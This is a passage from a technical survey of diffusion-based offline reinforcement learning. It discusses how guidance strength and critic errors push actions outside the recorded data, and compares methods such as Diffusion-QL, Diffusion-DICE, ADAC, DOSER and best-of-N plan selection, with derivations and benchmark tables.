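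Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) analysed this case in *What does guidance do?* for two equally common classes of data on separate intervals, $[-\alpha_2, -\alpha_1]$ and $[\alpha_1, \alpha_2]$. They proved that with exact scores and a large guidance strength $w$ towards the positive class, nearly all samples end up close to $\alpha_2$, the edge furthest from the other class. Their upper bound on the distance from that edge shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\ln w}$, so halving it requires raising $w$ to the fourth power. If the good drivers steered right by 15° to 25° and the bad ones steered left by the same angles, a strongly guided policy would almost always steer close to 25° right.

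The earlier two-point dataset, with steering left at −1 and right at +1, shows how this happens. With noise of standard deviation $s$, the unconditional estimate of the clean action is $\tanh(x/s^2)$, and the estimate conditioned on "right" is always 1. The guided estimate is therefore

$$1 + (\omega - 1)\big(1 - \tanh(x/s^2)\big).$$

For $\omega = 5$ and $x = 1$, this is 4.02 when $s = 2$, 1.95 when $s = 1$ and 1.003 when $s = 0.5$. Early on, the sampler moves toward a point far beyond the data. As the noise falls, the sample clearly belongs to the right-hand class, the two estimates agree, and the sample returns to 1. For data on an interval, the same overshoot carries samples past the far edge, and they then return only to that edge.

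The return depends on accurate scores in a region that training inputs rarely reach. Suppose that beyond the data the conditional estimate is 1.1 and the unconditional one is 0.8, when both should be 1. With $\omega = 5$, the guided estimate is $0.8 + 5 \times 0.3 = 2.3$, so errors of 0.1 and −0.2 have become an error of 1.3. Equal errors would not grow, so it matters how closely the errors in the network's two predictions match.

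Chidambaram and colleagues also proved that such errors can send almost every sample outside the support when guidance is strong enough. For any average score error $\epsilon$, however small, they constructed data and scores for which this happens. The guidance strength at which their proof applies grows as $\sqrt{\ln\ln(1/\epsilon)}$, apart from constants and smaller factors. Reducing the error from a millionth to a trillionth raises this expression by only about 12%, so in the worst case a more accurate network permits hardly any more guidance.

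This doesn't contradict Pidstrigach's earlier theorem that a sampler with a bounded score error keeps the right support. That theorem assumes the error is bounded everywhere, whereas Chidambaram and colleagues bound only its average over noised data, so the error can be large where such data are rare. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the highest guidance strength at which samples do not swing outside the data and back.

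Cao, Wu and Chandramoorthy (2026), in *On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance*, proved a more reassuring result. They assume that the data are a mixture of labelled classes, in any number of dimensions, and that each class lies on a bounded set that is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). With exact scores, guided samples then converge to the support of the chosen class with probability 1 for every $\omega \ge 1$, with or without fresh noise, and for many choices of step size. Based on numerical experiments, they conjecture that this often holds for non-convex sets too. They attribute implausible samples in practice to score errors or steps that are too coarse.

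The two papers agree. An interval includes its edges, so samples that concentrate there have still converged to the right support. Samples fall outside it only in Chidambaram and colleagues' construction with inexact scores, a case that Cao and colleagues exclude. That construction is the more relevant warning for a deployed policy because no learned score is exact, but it shows only that failure is possible, not how often trained networks fail.

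Neither result covers a typical planner. Both concern guidance towards one of a few labels, whereas Decision Diffuser conditions on a continuous return. The convexity assumption also fails in the obstacle example if steering left and steering right both count as good, because the line between them includes driving straight ahead. It can fail for maze routes too, because the average of two routes around a wall can pass through the wall.

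### Guidance as policy improvement

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, gave a theoretical reason to expect that guidance raises the return. Their method, CFGRL, uses the advantage $A(s,a)$, which is the value of an action minus the average value of the behaviour policy's actions in that state. They proved that a policy of the form

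$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \beta(a \mid s)\, f\big(A(s,a)\big)^{\omega}$$

improves on the behaviour policy $\beta$ if $f$ is non-negative and never decreases, and that a higher $\omega$ improves it further. They warn that a policy far from $\beta$ may still perform badly because it reaches different states.

The simplest version of CFGRL labels an action 1 if its advantage is at least zero and 0 otherwise, then steers the policy towards actions labelled 1. Frans and colleagues compared it with advantage-weighted regression, which imitates the data but gives better actions more weight, using the same critic for both. CFGRL scored higher on 12 of 18 tasks, lower on 5 and equal on 1. Its success rate was 100% in a large PointMaze, compared with 70% for advantage-weighted regression, but only 20% in a large AntMaze, compared with 50%.

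Performance generally rose with $\omega$ until $\omega$ reached what Frans and colleagues call a divergence point. Their theorem doesn't explain this rise for the 0/1 label, because $0^\omega = 0$ and $1^\omega = 1$, so the policy in the formula is the same for every positive $\omega$. The gain above $\omega = 1$ must come from something else, perhaps from the push away from bad actions that Chidambaram and colleagues describe, or from a network that blurs the label. If the push is responsible, it both improves the return and moves actions towards the edge of the data.

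A second version conditions on a goal instead of an advantage label and needs no critic. The probability of reaching the goal takes the place of $f$ and can have any value between 0 and 1, so here the theorem does predict a benefit from a higher $\omega$. The comparison also isolates the guidance strength, since $\omega = 1$ is ordinary imitation conditioned on a goal. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

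| Task | $\omega = 1$ | $\omega = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, giant | 4 | 30 |
| PointMaze with teleporters | 46 | 41 |
| AntMaze, medium | 42 | 53 |
| Humanoid in a medium maze | 8 | 19 |
| Moving one cube, from images | 13 | 37 |
| Moving two cubes, from images | 10 | 7 |

Across all 24 tasks, the stronger guidance did better on 17, worse on 3 and equally well on 4. This is good evidence that moderate guidance can help, but it doesn't show whether the actions stayed within the data, because Frans and colleagues measured only performance. CFGRL lets a designer change $\omega$ without retraining, but finding the best value requires running the policy, which someone with only a dataset can't do.

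### A robot model that limits its guidance

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to real robots at the company Physical Intelligence. Its model, $\pi^*_{0.6}$, uses flow matching to generate short sequences of arm movements from camera images and written instructions. A separate network estimates how many steps remain until the task succeeds. The training input includes the text "Advantage: positive" if an action improves on that estimate by more than a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. After training, the robot acts with the positive label in the model's input.

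Amin and colleagues warn that high guidance weights can drive actions to the "corners" of their support and make the robot's movements too aggressive. This matches what Chidambaram and colleagues proved for intervals. Amin and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the threshold, evaluate the model at $\omega = 1$ by default, and use values of about 1.5 to 2.5 where extra guidance helps. They set the threshold so that about 30% of the demonstrations count as positive during the initial training, and about 40% of the robot's own attempts later. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where imitation was successful but slow, they raise the threshold so that only 10% count as positive.

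Using a stricter threshold is a safer way to seek better actions than raising $\omega$. If actions follow $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and larger ones are better, the best 40% average 0.97 and the best 10% average 1.75. These are all recorded actions, whereas guidance with $\omega = 5$ in the earlier example produced a distribution centred on 5. However, a stricter threshold leaves the network fewer examples of good actions to learn from. The threshold also depends on the value estimates, so errors in them can cause a bad action to be labelled as positive.

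One trained robot made espresso for 13 hours, another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours, and others assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except folding varied laundry. For varied laundry and espresso, the final model completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as it did before practicing on the robot, and it failed about half as often.

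These gains relied on data collected after the initial offline training. The robots attempted each task, people labelled the outcomes and sometimes corrected the robots, and Amin and colleagues retrained the model on this new data. For box assembly, each of two rounds added 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections. The results therefore show that advantage conditioning works well with fresh data, but are little evidence of how reliable it would be without any.

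O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026), in *DistAL*, tested the same approach with a related robot model and much less data. With 50 demonstrations and 50 labelled attempts for each of two tasks, advantage conditioning raised the average success rate from 44% to 60%. Replacing the constant penalty for each time step with one based on how far the camera images were from the training images raised it further, to 69.5%. In simulation, success fell from 78% to 64% when they rearranged the objects, and from 77% to about 65% when they changed the instructions. The decline was almost the same with either penalty. O'Mahoney and Havoutis suggest that these scenes looked familiar but called for different behaviour.

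### Changing the strength while the system runs

A fixed strength applies the same push whether or not the condition suits the current situation. In *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, Seo and Joa (2026) instead chose a new strength at every denoising step of Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that writes down its reasoning and then generates a trajectory. The condition is the written reasoning rather than a return, so $\omega = 0$ removes the reasoning's influence and $\omega = 1$ gives the original model.

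With the starting noise fixed, the model generates a trajectory deterministically. Seo and Joa could therefore stop at any denoising step, try each guidance strength for that step, finish the trajectory and score it against the recorded drive. They trained small networks to predict these scores, with a penalty for moving away from a reference strength. In operation, the networks choose the strength without the recorded drive.

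On a driving benchmark that compares plans with trajectories rated by people, the original model scored 8.24. The best fixed strength, 0.75, scored about the same, while $\omega = 2$ lowered the score to 7.97. The adaptive method reached 8.30. In a driving simulator, it completed 262 of 300 scenes without an at-fault collision or leaving the road, compared with 252 for the original model. Each scene was run once, so this is modest evidence of an improvement. There is clearer evidence that amplifying a condition made the plans worse, probably because the condition itself was often wrong. A planner has a similar problem when it conditions on a return it can't reach from its current state.

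## Errors in the learned value function

A sampler can follow its guidance exactly and still produce a bad action if the critic that provides the guidance is wrong. The effect of these errors is disproportionate to their frequency, because a policy that maximises the critic's value estimates moves towards the actions the critic overrates.

### How the critic comes to overrate unseen actions

A critic's training targets include its own predictions for actions that the data may not cover. *Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Yan and Zhao, 2025) notes that this bootstrapping can amplify extrapolation error into large overestimates of value.

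Choosing the highest-rated action favours actions whose value the critic overestimates, so its random errors do not average out. Suppose ten unseen actions are all worth 0, and the critic's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimates average 0, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.5. With 100 such actions, the highest averages about 2.5.

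Bootstrapping then multiplies the excess. Suppose the policy's choice adds an excess $b$ to the value of every next state. A recorded action's value inherits that excess, plus the error that the next state's value already had, both discounted by $\gamma$. The error $e$ therefore settles where

$$e = \gamma\,(b + e), \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{\gamma\, b}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, an excess of 0.1 per step becomes an error of 9.9. This error also affects the values of recorded actions, even those the data cover well.

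A learned diffusion model occasionally produces actions that fall between the recorded ones, and training a policy to maximize the critic's value estimates can make such actions common. The critic can overestimate the value of these unseen actions. Such errors would be rare if the policy proposed only actions like the recorded ones.

### The Diffusion-QL objective

Diffusion-QL, the method whose imitation half appeared earlier, trains its policy on two terms at once. In Chen and colleagues' notation, the loss is

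$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}(\theta) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[Q(s,a)\big].$$

The imitation term is the usual noise-prediction loss on recorded actions. For the second term, the policy generates an action by running all its denoising steps, and training adjusts the network to increase the critic's value for that action. At $\alpha = 0$ the policy only imitates. Raising $\alpha$ makes the policy somewhat less accurate on the recorded actions but increases the predicted value of the actions it generates.

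The imitation term is a weaker barrier than it may seem, because it checks only whether the policy can reproduce the recorded actions. It doesn't check where the rest of the policy's probability goes. To see the effect, treat the imitation loss as the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over recorded actions, which diffusion training approximately minimises. Let the policy match the behaviour policy except that it moves a share $\varepsilon$ of its probability to unseen actions, which the critic rates $\Delta$ higher than the recorded ones. Every recorded action becomes less likely by a factor of $1-\varepsilon$, so the loss changes by

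$$-\log(1-\varepsilon) \;-\; \alpha\,\varepsilon\,\Delta.$$

Moving 1% of the probability to unseen actions adds only about 0.01 to the imitation loss. The share that minimises the total loss is zero when $\alpha\Delta$ is at most 1, and $1 - 1/(\alpha\Delta)$ above that. The policy should therefore take unseen actions 9% of the time at $\alpha\Delta = 1.1$ and half the time at $\alpha\Delta = 2$.

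These shares are not predictions, because a real network can't move its probability around so freely, but they do show why $\alpha$ is hard to choose. The same $\alpha$ can be harmless with one critic and disastrous with another, depending on how far the critic overrates actions missing from the data. Doubling all the rewards also doubles $\Delta$, which changes the balance even though the task is the same. By contrast, the constraint discussed earlier, a limit on the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \beta)$, stops the policy from giving any probability to actions that the behaviour policy could never take, because the divergence would then be infinite.

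### A ring of actions with an overrated centre

*Diffusion-DICE* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes a small example that shows methods exploiting a critic's errors. Each action is a point in a plane, and the recorded actions form a ring around an empty hole. The true reward rises outward from the centre towards two peaks, so the best actions lie on the ring's outer edge. A reward model trained on the recorded actions is accurate on the ring but gives falsely high values to actions in the hole. A diffusion model trained on the same actions also fits the ring well, but it can occasionally produce an action in the hole.

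The example has a single decision and no later states, so bootstrapping plays no part. Extrapolation alone makes the hole look attractive.

Mao and colleagues compared three methods:

- QGPO uses only guidance. It is the offline reinforcement learning version of contrastive energy prediction, the technique from Lu, Chen and colleagues for learning the exact guidance term. It learns its guidance from actions that the imitation model generates, including those in the hole. The guidance therefore points towards the hole, and the final actions drift there.
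- IDQL uses only selection. It generates many unguided actions and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. A large batch is likely to include the best recorded kind of action, but it is also more likely to include an action in the hole, which then wins.
- Diffusion-DICE learns its guidance from recorded actions alone, generates a few guided actions and selects among those. Its actions end up on the outer edge, where the true reward is highest.

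QGPO fails even though its guidance can be mathematically exact for the imitation model's distribution and the learned reward, because both are inaccurate in the hole. Mao and colleagues note that adding a selection step would not help, since the candidates would already be in the wrong place.

Diffusion-DICE gives each recorded action a weight $w(s,a)$. The weight estimates how much more often an improved policy would reach that state and take that action than the dataset does. (DICE stands for distribution correction estimation, a family of methods that learn such ratios.) The guidance must then be the gradient of $\log \mathbb{E}[w(s,a_0) \mid a_k]$, where $a_k$ is the noisy action. This has the same form as the exact term derived earlier, with $w$ in place of $e^J$. Mao and colleagues turn the estimation into a convex problem that uses only recorded actions. One loss with the required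 minimum is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w(s,a_0)\,e^{-g(s,a_k,k)} + g(s,a_k,k)\,\big].$$

For a given noisy action, setting the derivative with respect to $g$ to zero gives $g = \log \mathbb{E}[w \mid a_k]$. Each training example needs one recorded action, its weight and a noised copy. Contrastive energy prediction needs several actions per state, so it has to generate them, which introduces the overrated actions into training.

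Diffusion-DICE also trains its critic without using unseen actions. The critic's target is $r + \gamma V(s')$, where $V$ is a separate estimate of a state's value, also learned from recorded actions. The critic evaluates generated actions only in the final selection, when there are few of them and the guidance has already moved them towards high-value regions that the data covers well.

Mao and colleagues designed the toy problem so that the reward model would overestimate rewards in the hole. If it had underestimated them, all three methods would have avoided the hole. They also tested the idea on D4RL tasks, where the errors were not built in by design. Using the same critic and the same imitation model, they ran ten episodes with the guidance and ten with selection alone. The guided version earned higher returns, and the critic's values were less inflated relative to those returns. This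 supports their explanation better than a benchmark ranking would, because only the guidance differed. However, the comparison doesn't measure how many actions fell outside the data.

### Measuring how often guidance leaves the data

Sun and Cheng provide the most direct measurement. Their method steers a diffusion policy without using the critic's gradient. A critic first ranks all recorded actions by advantage, and the top 20% count as good. One network then learns two noise predictions, or "heads": a background head trained on all the data and a good head trained only on the good actions.

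At each denoising step, the heads propose two Gaussian distributions for the next, less noisy action, with means $\mu_u$ and $\mu_c$ (good) and the same variance $\sigma_k^2$. After the sampler draws $a_{k-1}$, it calculates how much better the good head explains the draw:

$$\ell_k = \frac{\lVert a_{k-1} - \mu_u\rVert^2 - \lVert a_{k-1} - \mu_c\rVert^2}{2\sigma_k^2}.$$

The running total $\ell$ of these numbers is the evidence for the good head. It controls a gate between 0 and 1, which sets the mean for the next draw:

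$$\mu = \mu_u + \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell-\tau)/\delta}}\,(\mu_c - \mu_u).$$

The sampler follows the background head when $\ell$ is well below the threshold $\tau$ and the good head when $\ell$ is well above it. The number $\delta$ sets how abruptly the gate opens. The gate never exceeds 1, so the sampler, unlike strong classifier-free guidance, doesn't extrapolate beyond the good head.

Sun and Cheng set $\tau$ by generating 3,000 to 5,000 actions and picking the value that the final evidence exceeds for a chosen share $\alpha$ of them (unrelated to the weight $\alpha$ in Diffusion-QL). Because these calibration runs use the gated sampler itself, the gate will open for about a share $\alpha$ of all generated actions in similar states, whether or not a better action was available. Sun and Cheng's description of $\alpha$ as a false-alarm rate (the probability of accepting the good head when the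 background head is correct) is therefore misleading.

The gate also reinforces itself, because opening it moves the sample towards the good head's proposal, which then counts as further evidence for that head. If the background head acted alone, the evidence would reach $\tau$ with probability at most $e^{-\tau}$. In one Hopper experiment in *LRT-Diffusion*, the threshold $\tau$ for $\alpha = 10\%$ was 5.58, which gives a limit of 0.4%, and the measured rate was 0.05%. So $\alpha$ is better understood as a limit on how often the policy departs from plain imitation. The largest $\alpha$ that Sun and Cheng tried was 20%.

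The table compares the gate with ordinary Q-guidance, which adds the critic's gradient at each step, and with a combination of the two. All three used the same kind of diffusion training. The "medium-replay" datasets contain the varied experience of an agent in training, while the "medium" datasets come from a single partly trained policy. Each cell gives the average return, followed by the out-of-distribution (OOD) rate, which is the share of generated actions outside the estimated support.

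| Dataset | Gate | Q-guidance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 329, 1.8% | 363, 6.3% | 366, 6.7% |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 558, 1.1% | 598, 13.1% | 615, 13.9% |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 315, 0.4% | 373, 3.8% | 375, 3.9% |
| Hopper, medium | 744, 9.2% | 1,176, 9.3% | 1,197, 11.3% |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 3,526, 3.6% | 4,404, 5.1% | 4,452, 5.0% |
| Walker2d, medium | 568, 10.8% | 2,282, 5.3% | 2,448, 4.9% |

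On the medium-replay data, the gate had a lower OOD rate than Q-guidance, by a factor of 3 on Hopper, 9 on Walker2d and 12 on HalfCheetah. Its returns were also 7% to 16% lower. The HalfCheetah returns varied so much between training runs that the difference of 40 could easily be due to chance, but the difference in OOD rates is far too large for that.

On the medium Hopper data, however, the gate lost over a third of the return without reducing the OOD rate. On the medium Walker2d data, its OOD rate was twice that of Q-guidance and its return was a quarter as high. *LRT-Diffusion* suggests that the best-scoring setting on Walker2d may have used a large $\alpha$, which opens the gate more often. The labelling may also contribute. The top 20% is chosen across the whole dataset, so some states may have no actions labelled good, and the good head has to extrapolate there. These results show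 that a policy can leave its data even without following a critic's gradient, and that following the gradient does not always take it far from the data.

Adding the gate to Q-guidance produced the highest return on every dataset, by 0.5% to 7%. This is weak evidence that the gate helps, because Sun and Cheng report the best setting for each method and tried 25 settings for the combination but only five for Q-guidance alone. The combination's OOD rate was usually similar to or higher than that of Q-guidance alone, so the gate did little to restrain the critic's gradient.

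Choosing settings by return also affects the main comparison, because a weaker Q-gradient might have had a much lower OOD rate with only slightly lower return. However, Sun and Cheng plot the other settings and report that the gate offered a better trade-off between return and OOD rate on the Hopper and Walker2d medium-replay data.

The nearest-neighbour test used to measure these OOD rates flags about 5% of recorded actions. Compared with that baseline, Q-guidance produced clearly more OOD actions on HalfCheetah medium-replay and Hopper medium, slightly more on Hopper medium-replay, and little or no more on the other three datasets. The table omits unguided imitation, so it doesn't show how much of each rate comes from the diffusion model alone. The test also covers only states from the dataset.

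These policies were also weak. Their two HalfCheetah medium-replay returns, 558 and 598, correspond to D4RL scores of about 7, whereas Chen and colleagues list 36.6 for plain imitation and 47.8 for Diffusion-QL on the same dataset. Sun and Cheng wanted to isolate the effect of guidance rather than maximize returns, but the 13% OOD rate of such a weak policy may not carry over to a well-tuned one.

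### From the OOD rate to lost return

Sun and Cheng connect the OOD rate to the critic's error with a simple bound. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{in}}$ be the critic's largest error on actions within the support, $\varepsilon_{\text{out}}$ its largest error outside, and $\nu = \varepsilon_{\text{out}} - \varepsilon_{\text{in}}$. For a policy $\pi$ with OOD rate $\eta(\pi)$, the average error of the critic is at most

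$$\varepsilon_{\text{in}} + \nu\,\eta(\pi).$$

Straying from the data therefore raises the average error by at most the OOD rate times the extra error outside the data. Suppose the critic's values can be wrong by up to 5 within the data and up to 105 outside it. The average error is then at most 18.1 if the OOD rate is 13.1%, and at most 6.1 if the rate is 1.1%.

This is an upper limit on the harm, which can be much smaller. The critic's estimates may be close for most unseen actions and far off for a few, and an action whose value it overestimates may still be better than the recorded ones.

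To compare two policies, Sun and Cheng apply the bound to each. Write $\pi_g$ for the gated policy and $\pi_Q$ for the Q-guided one. The gated policy's advantage in true value is at least

$$\big(\text{its advantage according to the critic}\big) - 2\varepsilon_{\text{in}} - \nu\,\big[\eta(\pi_Q) + \eta(\pi_g)\big].$$

With the numbers above, the amount to subtract is $10 + 14.2 = 24.2$. The gated policy is guaranteed to be better only if the critic rates its actions at least 24.2 higher on average than the Q-guided actions. But Q-guidance moves actions towards those the critic rates highly, so the critic will usually rate the Q-guided actions higher. The guarantee will therefore rarely apply when the critic overrates unseen actions, which is the case that motivates it.

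Oddly, the formula also gives the gated policy a weaker guarantee when the Q-guided policy strays more from the data, because in the worst case the critic underrates those unseen actions. The inequality limits how much the critic's ratings can distort a comparison, but it can't show that straying lowers the return.

Sun and Cheng also argue that the gated policy's OOD rate is at most about $\alpha$ if actions stay within the support whenever the gate stays closed. In the Hopper experiment with $\alpha = 1\%$, the measured OOD rate was 2.0%, which exceeds this limit, at least by the nearest-neighbour measure. In a stress test, they doubled the noise that the background head added during sampling but kept the threshold the same. At $\alpha = 10\%$, this raised the OOD rate from 2% to 20% and cut the return from 361 to 128.

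### When an unseen action is better

If the recorded behaviour is poor, the best action may not be in the dataset, and a method that treats every unseen action as dangerous will never find it. Chen and colleagues argue this using a maze where a point has to reach a goal. They collected 853 successful but roundabout trajectories that passed the obstacles by a left, middle or right route. The shortest possible path takes about 142 steps. No recorded trajectory took fewer than 175, and only 19% took fewer than 300.

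Diffusion-QL mostly kept to the three recorded routes and shortened them moderately. Chen and colleagues' method, ADAC (advantage-based diffusion actor-critic), often went straight from the start to the goal, which no recording did. The comparison shows that the imitation term can hold a policy close to its data even when the data are poor. It doesn't quite show that ADAC chose out-of-distribution actions, because a straight route can be new as a whole while each step resembles an action recorded nearby. Chen and colleagues did not measure how often actions were out of distribution.

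ADAC keeps the Diffusion-QL loss for the policy and changes the critic's targets. It judges an action by where it leads. A learned model of the environment predicts the next state, and a value function $V$, trained only on recorded transitions, rates that state. ADAC also predicts and rates the next states for 25 actions $a_1, \dots, a_{25}$ from an imitation model. The action's advantage is

$$A(a \mid s) = V(s'_a) - \text{quantile}_\kappa\big\{V(s'_{a_1}), \dots, V(s'_{a_{25}})\big\},$$

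where $s'_a$ is the predicted next state after action $a$. With $\kappa = 0.75$, an action has a positive advantage if it leads somewhere better than about three quarters of the imitated actions do. The critic's target becomes

$$r + \gamma\,\big[Q(s',a') + \lambda A(a' \mid s')\big],$$

so the critic learns higher values where the policy's next action has a positive advantage, and lower values where it has a negative one.

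Chen and colleagues prove that this changes the critic's final values by at most $2\lambda R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. This bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, it equals $20{,}000\,\lambda$, while the true values lie between −100 and 100.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Diffusion-QL, are more cautious in *Beyond Penalization* about where an action leads. Their method, DOSER, trains one diffusion model on the recorded actions in each state and another on the recorded states. To test an action, it adds noise, removes the noise in a single step and measures how far the result is from the original. An action counts as out-of-distribution if this error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on recorded actions.

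DOSER then predicts the next state for each flagged action. The action counts as beneficial only if that state passes the same kind of test and has at least as high a value as the state after the best of ten imitated actions. The critic learns to give beneficial actions a bonus based on the difference between the two values, and to rate all other flagged actions close to the lowest possible value. The policy is a conventional network trained to maximise the critic's ratings, with no imitation term. The diffusion models flag unfamiliar actions and states and supply the ten imitated actions, but do not generate the policy's actions.

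DOSER's selective treatment of flagged actions helped a little on the nine D4RL running and hopping datasets, but most of the method's strong performance remained without it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared the full method with a version that penalised every flagged action and another that spared the beneficial ones without giving them a bonus. On average, the uniform penalty scored 91.6, sparing the beneficial actions 92.1, and the full method 93.2. The full method's largest gain over the uniform penalty was on HalfCheetah medium-replay, from 58.8 to 63.0, and most of the other differences were within two points.

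ADAC and DOSER judge an unseen action by the state it is predicted to lead to. If that state is in the data, $V$ is probably fairly accurate there. But the prediction comes from an environment model trained on the same recordings, which don't contain the action either. The environment model therefore has to extrapolate instead of the critic. Its error may be smaller, because physical motion over one step is often smoother than long-term reward.

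The environment model's error may also be just as large. In the earlier example of two roads with a thin wall between them, the recordings contain no attempt to cross. An environment model trained on them could predict that a sharp turn puts the car on the other road, a familiar and possibly valuable state. ADAC would then raise the action's value, and DOSER would classify it as beneficial. Wang, Zhou and colleagues list the dependence on the environment model among the method's main limitations. The two rules also compare the values of next states but ignore the immediate reward, so they could favour an action that uses a lot of energy to reach a slightly better state.

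The benchmark scores are not enough to determine whether a policy needs to leave its data. The table gives the averages reported by Mao et al., Chen et al. and Wang et al. over the nine running and hopping datasets and over six AntMaze datasets.

| Method | What limits the use of unseen actions | Running and hopping | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-QL | An imitation term in the policy's loss | 88.0 | 69.6 |
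| QGPO | Sampling from an imitation model, with guidance | 86.6 | 78.3 |
| IDQL | Sampling from an imitation model, with selection | 82.1 | 79.2 |
| Diffusion-DICE | Critic and guidance learn from recorded actions only | 90.6 | 83.0 |
| ADAC | An imitation term, plus critic targets that depend on the predicted next state | 91.2 | 80.6 |
| DOSER | A penalty in the critic, except for actions with good predicted outcomes | 93.2 | not listed |

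ADAC, which seeks out unseen actions, scores 11 points higher than Diffusion-QL in AntMaze, where the reward comes only at the goal and most recordings are far from the best route. But Diffusion-DICE, which never trains on an unseen action, scores slightly higher than ADAC in AntMaze and almost as high on the other tasks. A large part of ADAC's gain could therefore come from a more accurate critic rather than from better actions outside the data. The methods also differ in their networks and tuning, so gaps of two or three points mean little.

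Q-Guided Flow (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) limits the critic's influence through the guidance strength. Lowering that strength weakens the push towards actions the critic overrates, but it also weakens the push towards good actions.

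## Selecting, correcting and rejecting planned trajectories

Instead of guiding the sampler, a designer can draw many plans and execute the one with the highest critic score. Other methods pull partly denoised plans back towards recorded trajectories, or discard plans that the robot probably couldn't carry out. These methods reduce some of the errors described so far, but they depend on the same recorded data and usually on the same critic.

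### Choosing the best of many plans

BCQ and IDQL propose several actions and execute the highest-rated one. *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ki, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes the diffusion policy SfBC as picking a candidate at random with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha Q}$. With enough candidates, this gives the KL-constrained policy from earlier without guidance during denoising.

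The planner that Lu and colleagues arrived at after training over 6,000 diffusion models applies selection to whole plans. At every time step, it does the following:

1. Draw 50 unguided plans, each starting from the robot's current state.
2. Rate each plan with the critic.
3. Take the best plan and use a second network to infer the action that leads to its next state.
4. Execute that action and start again from the new state.

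The critic learns to predict the return that followed each recorded trajectory. It never learns from its own predictions, so bootstrapping can't amplify its errors, but the critic can still predict badly for plans unlike the recorded ones.

Selection limits how much the critic can distort the distribution of plans. Let $p(A)$ be the share of unguided plans that belong to some set $A$, such as plans that go through walls. The chosen plan can belong to $A$ only if at least one of the $N$ candidates does, so

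$$\Pr[\text{chosen plan} \in A] \;\le\; 1 - (1 - p(A))^N \;\le\; N\,p(A).$$

Selecting from 50 candidates makes any kind of plan, good or bad, at most 50 times as common. Reward tilting has no such limit, because the factor $e^J$ can be any size. With selection, if 1% of unguided plans are good, 50 candidates include at least one good plan only about 40% of the time.

### Selection compared with guidance

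Lu and colleagues compared selection against reward-gradient guidance, classifier-free guidance towards a high return, and a single unguided plan. The first three rows of the table use the best of several strides (the number of time steps between planned states) for each method. The last row averages results over eight datasets in which a simulated robot hand turns a pen, hammers a nail, opens a door or moves a ball.

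| Tasks | One unguided plan | Best of 50 | Reward gradient | Classifier-free guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | 58.8 | 163.6 | 127.3 | 93.5 |
| AntMaze | 68.3 | 83.2 | 71.3 | 57.1 |
| Franka Kitchen | 64.5 | 83.8 | 62.3 | 88.6 |
| Robot hand | 60.9 | 69.5 | 62.0 | 67.7 |

Selection ranked first in every environment except the kitchen. Lu and colleagues suggest that this depends on the data, because the maze datasets contain many near-optimal trajectories, while most kitchen recordings are mediocre. That fits the bound above, since selection is unlikely to find a good plan that the model rarely samples.

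The team tuned the guidance strength for each task, and did the same with the target return for classifier-free guidance, which helped both methods. But the comparison also favoured selection, because the team first searched for the best planner overall, which used selection, and then swapped in the other methods one at a time. Guidance might have done better with a different network or stride, although this probably doesn't explain the 36-point gap in Maze2D.

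Selection also failed badly at one setting, AntMaze with a stride of 5, where it averaged 29.6, against 41.4 for a single unguided plan. On one of the four datasets it cut the score from 57.0 to 24.2, so the critic's preferred plans there were much worse than plans drawn at random.

### Why more candidates can make the choice worse

In the earlier example with unseen actions, the critic overrated the best of 10 by about 1.5 units and the best of 100 by about 2.5. With 500 equally good plans, it would overrate its top choice by about 3.

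Overrating the winner doesn't by itself make the choice bad. Suppose true values are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_v$, and the critic's errors are independent of them with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. If $m_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ standard normals, the chosen plan's true value exceeds the average by

$$m_N\,\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}}.$$

This grows with $N$ however noisy the critic is. Extra candidates can do harm only if the errors are less well behaved, for example if the critic rates a few terrible plans very highly.

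In the earlier two-point example, the smoothed network put about one sample in 1,300 between the recorded actions. Suppose a planner produces impossible plans at that rate, the critic scores them above all others, and executing one loses 10 units. The values of all other plans follow a standard normal distribution, and the critic estimates them without error.

| Candidates | Chance of choosing an impossible plan | Average true value of the chosen plan |
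|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0.8% | 1.45 |
| 50 | 3.8% | 1.79 |
| 100 | 7.4% | 1.58 |
| 500 | 32% | −1.13 |

Ki and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in some real tasks. They rebuilt the planner from the 6,000-model study and varied only the number of candidates:

| Tasks | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping | 60.2 | 80.4 | 81.2 | 83.0 | 83.8 |
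| Franka Kitchen | 52.9 | 71.4 | 75.5 | 74.8 | 67.2 |
| AntMaze | 71.0 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 79.9 | 75.0 |
| Maze2D | 39.7 | 125.4 | 141.9 | 158.5 | 164.2 |

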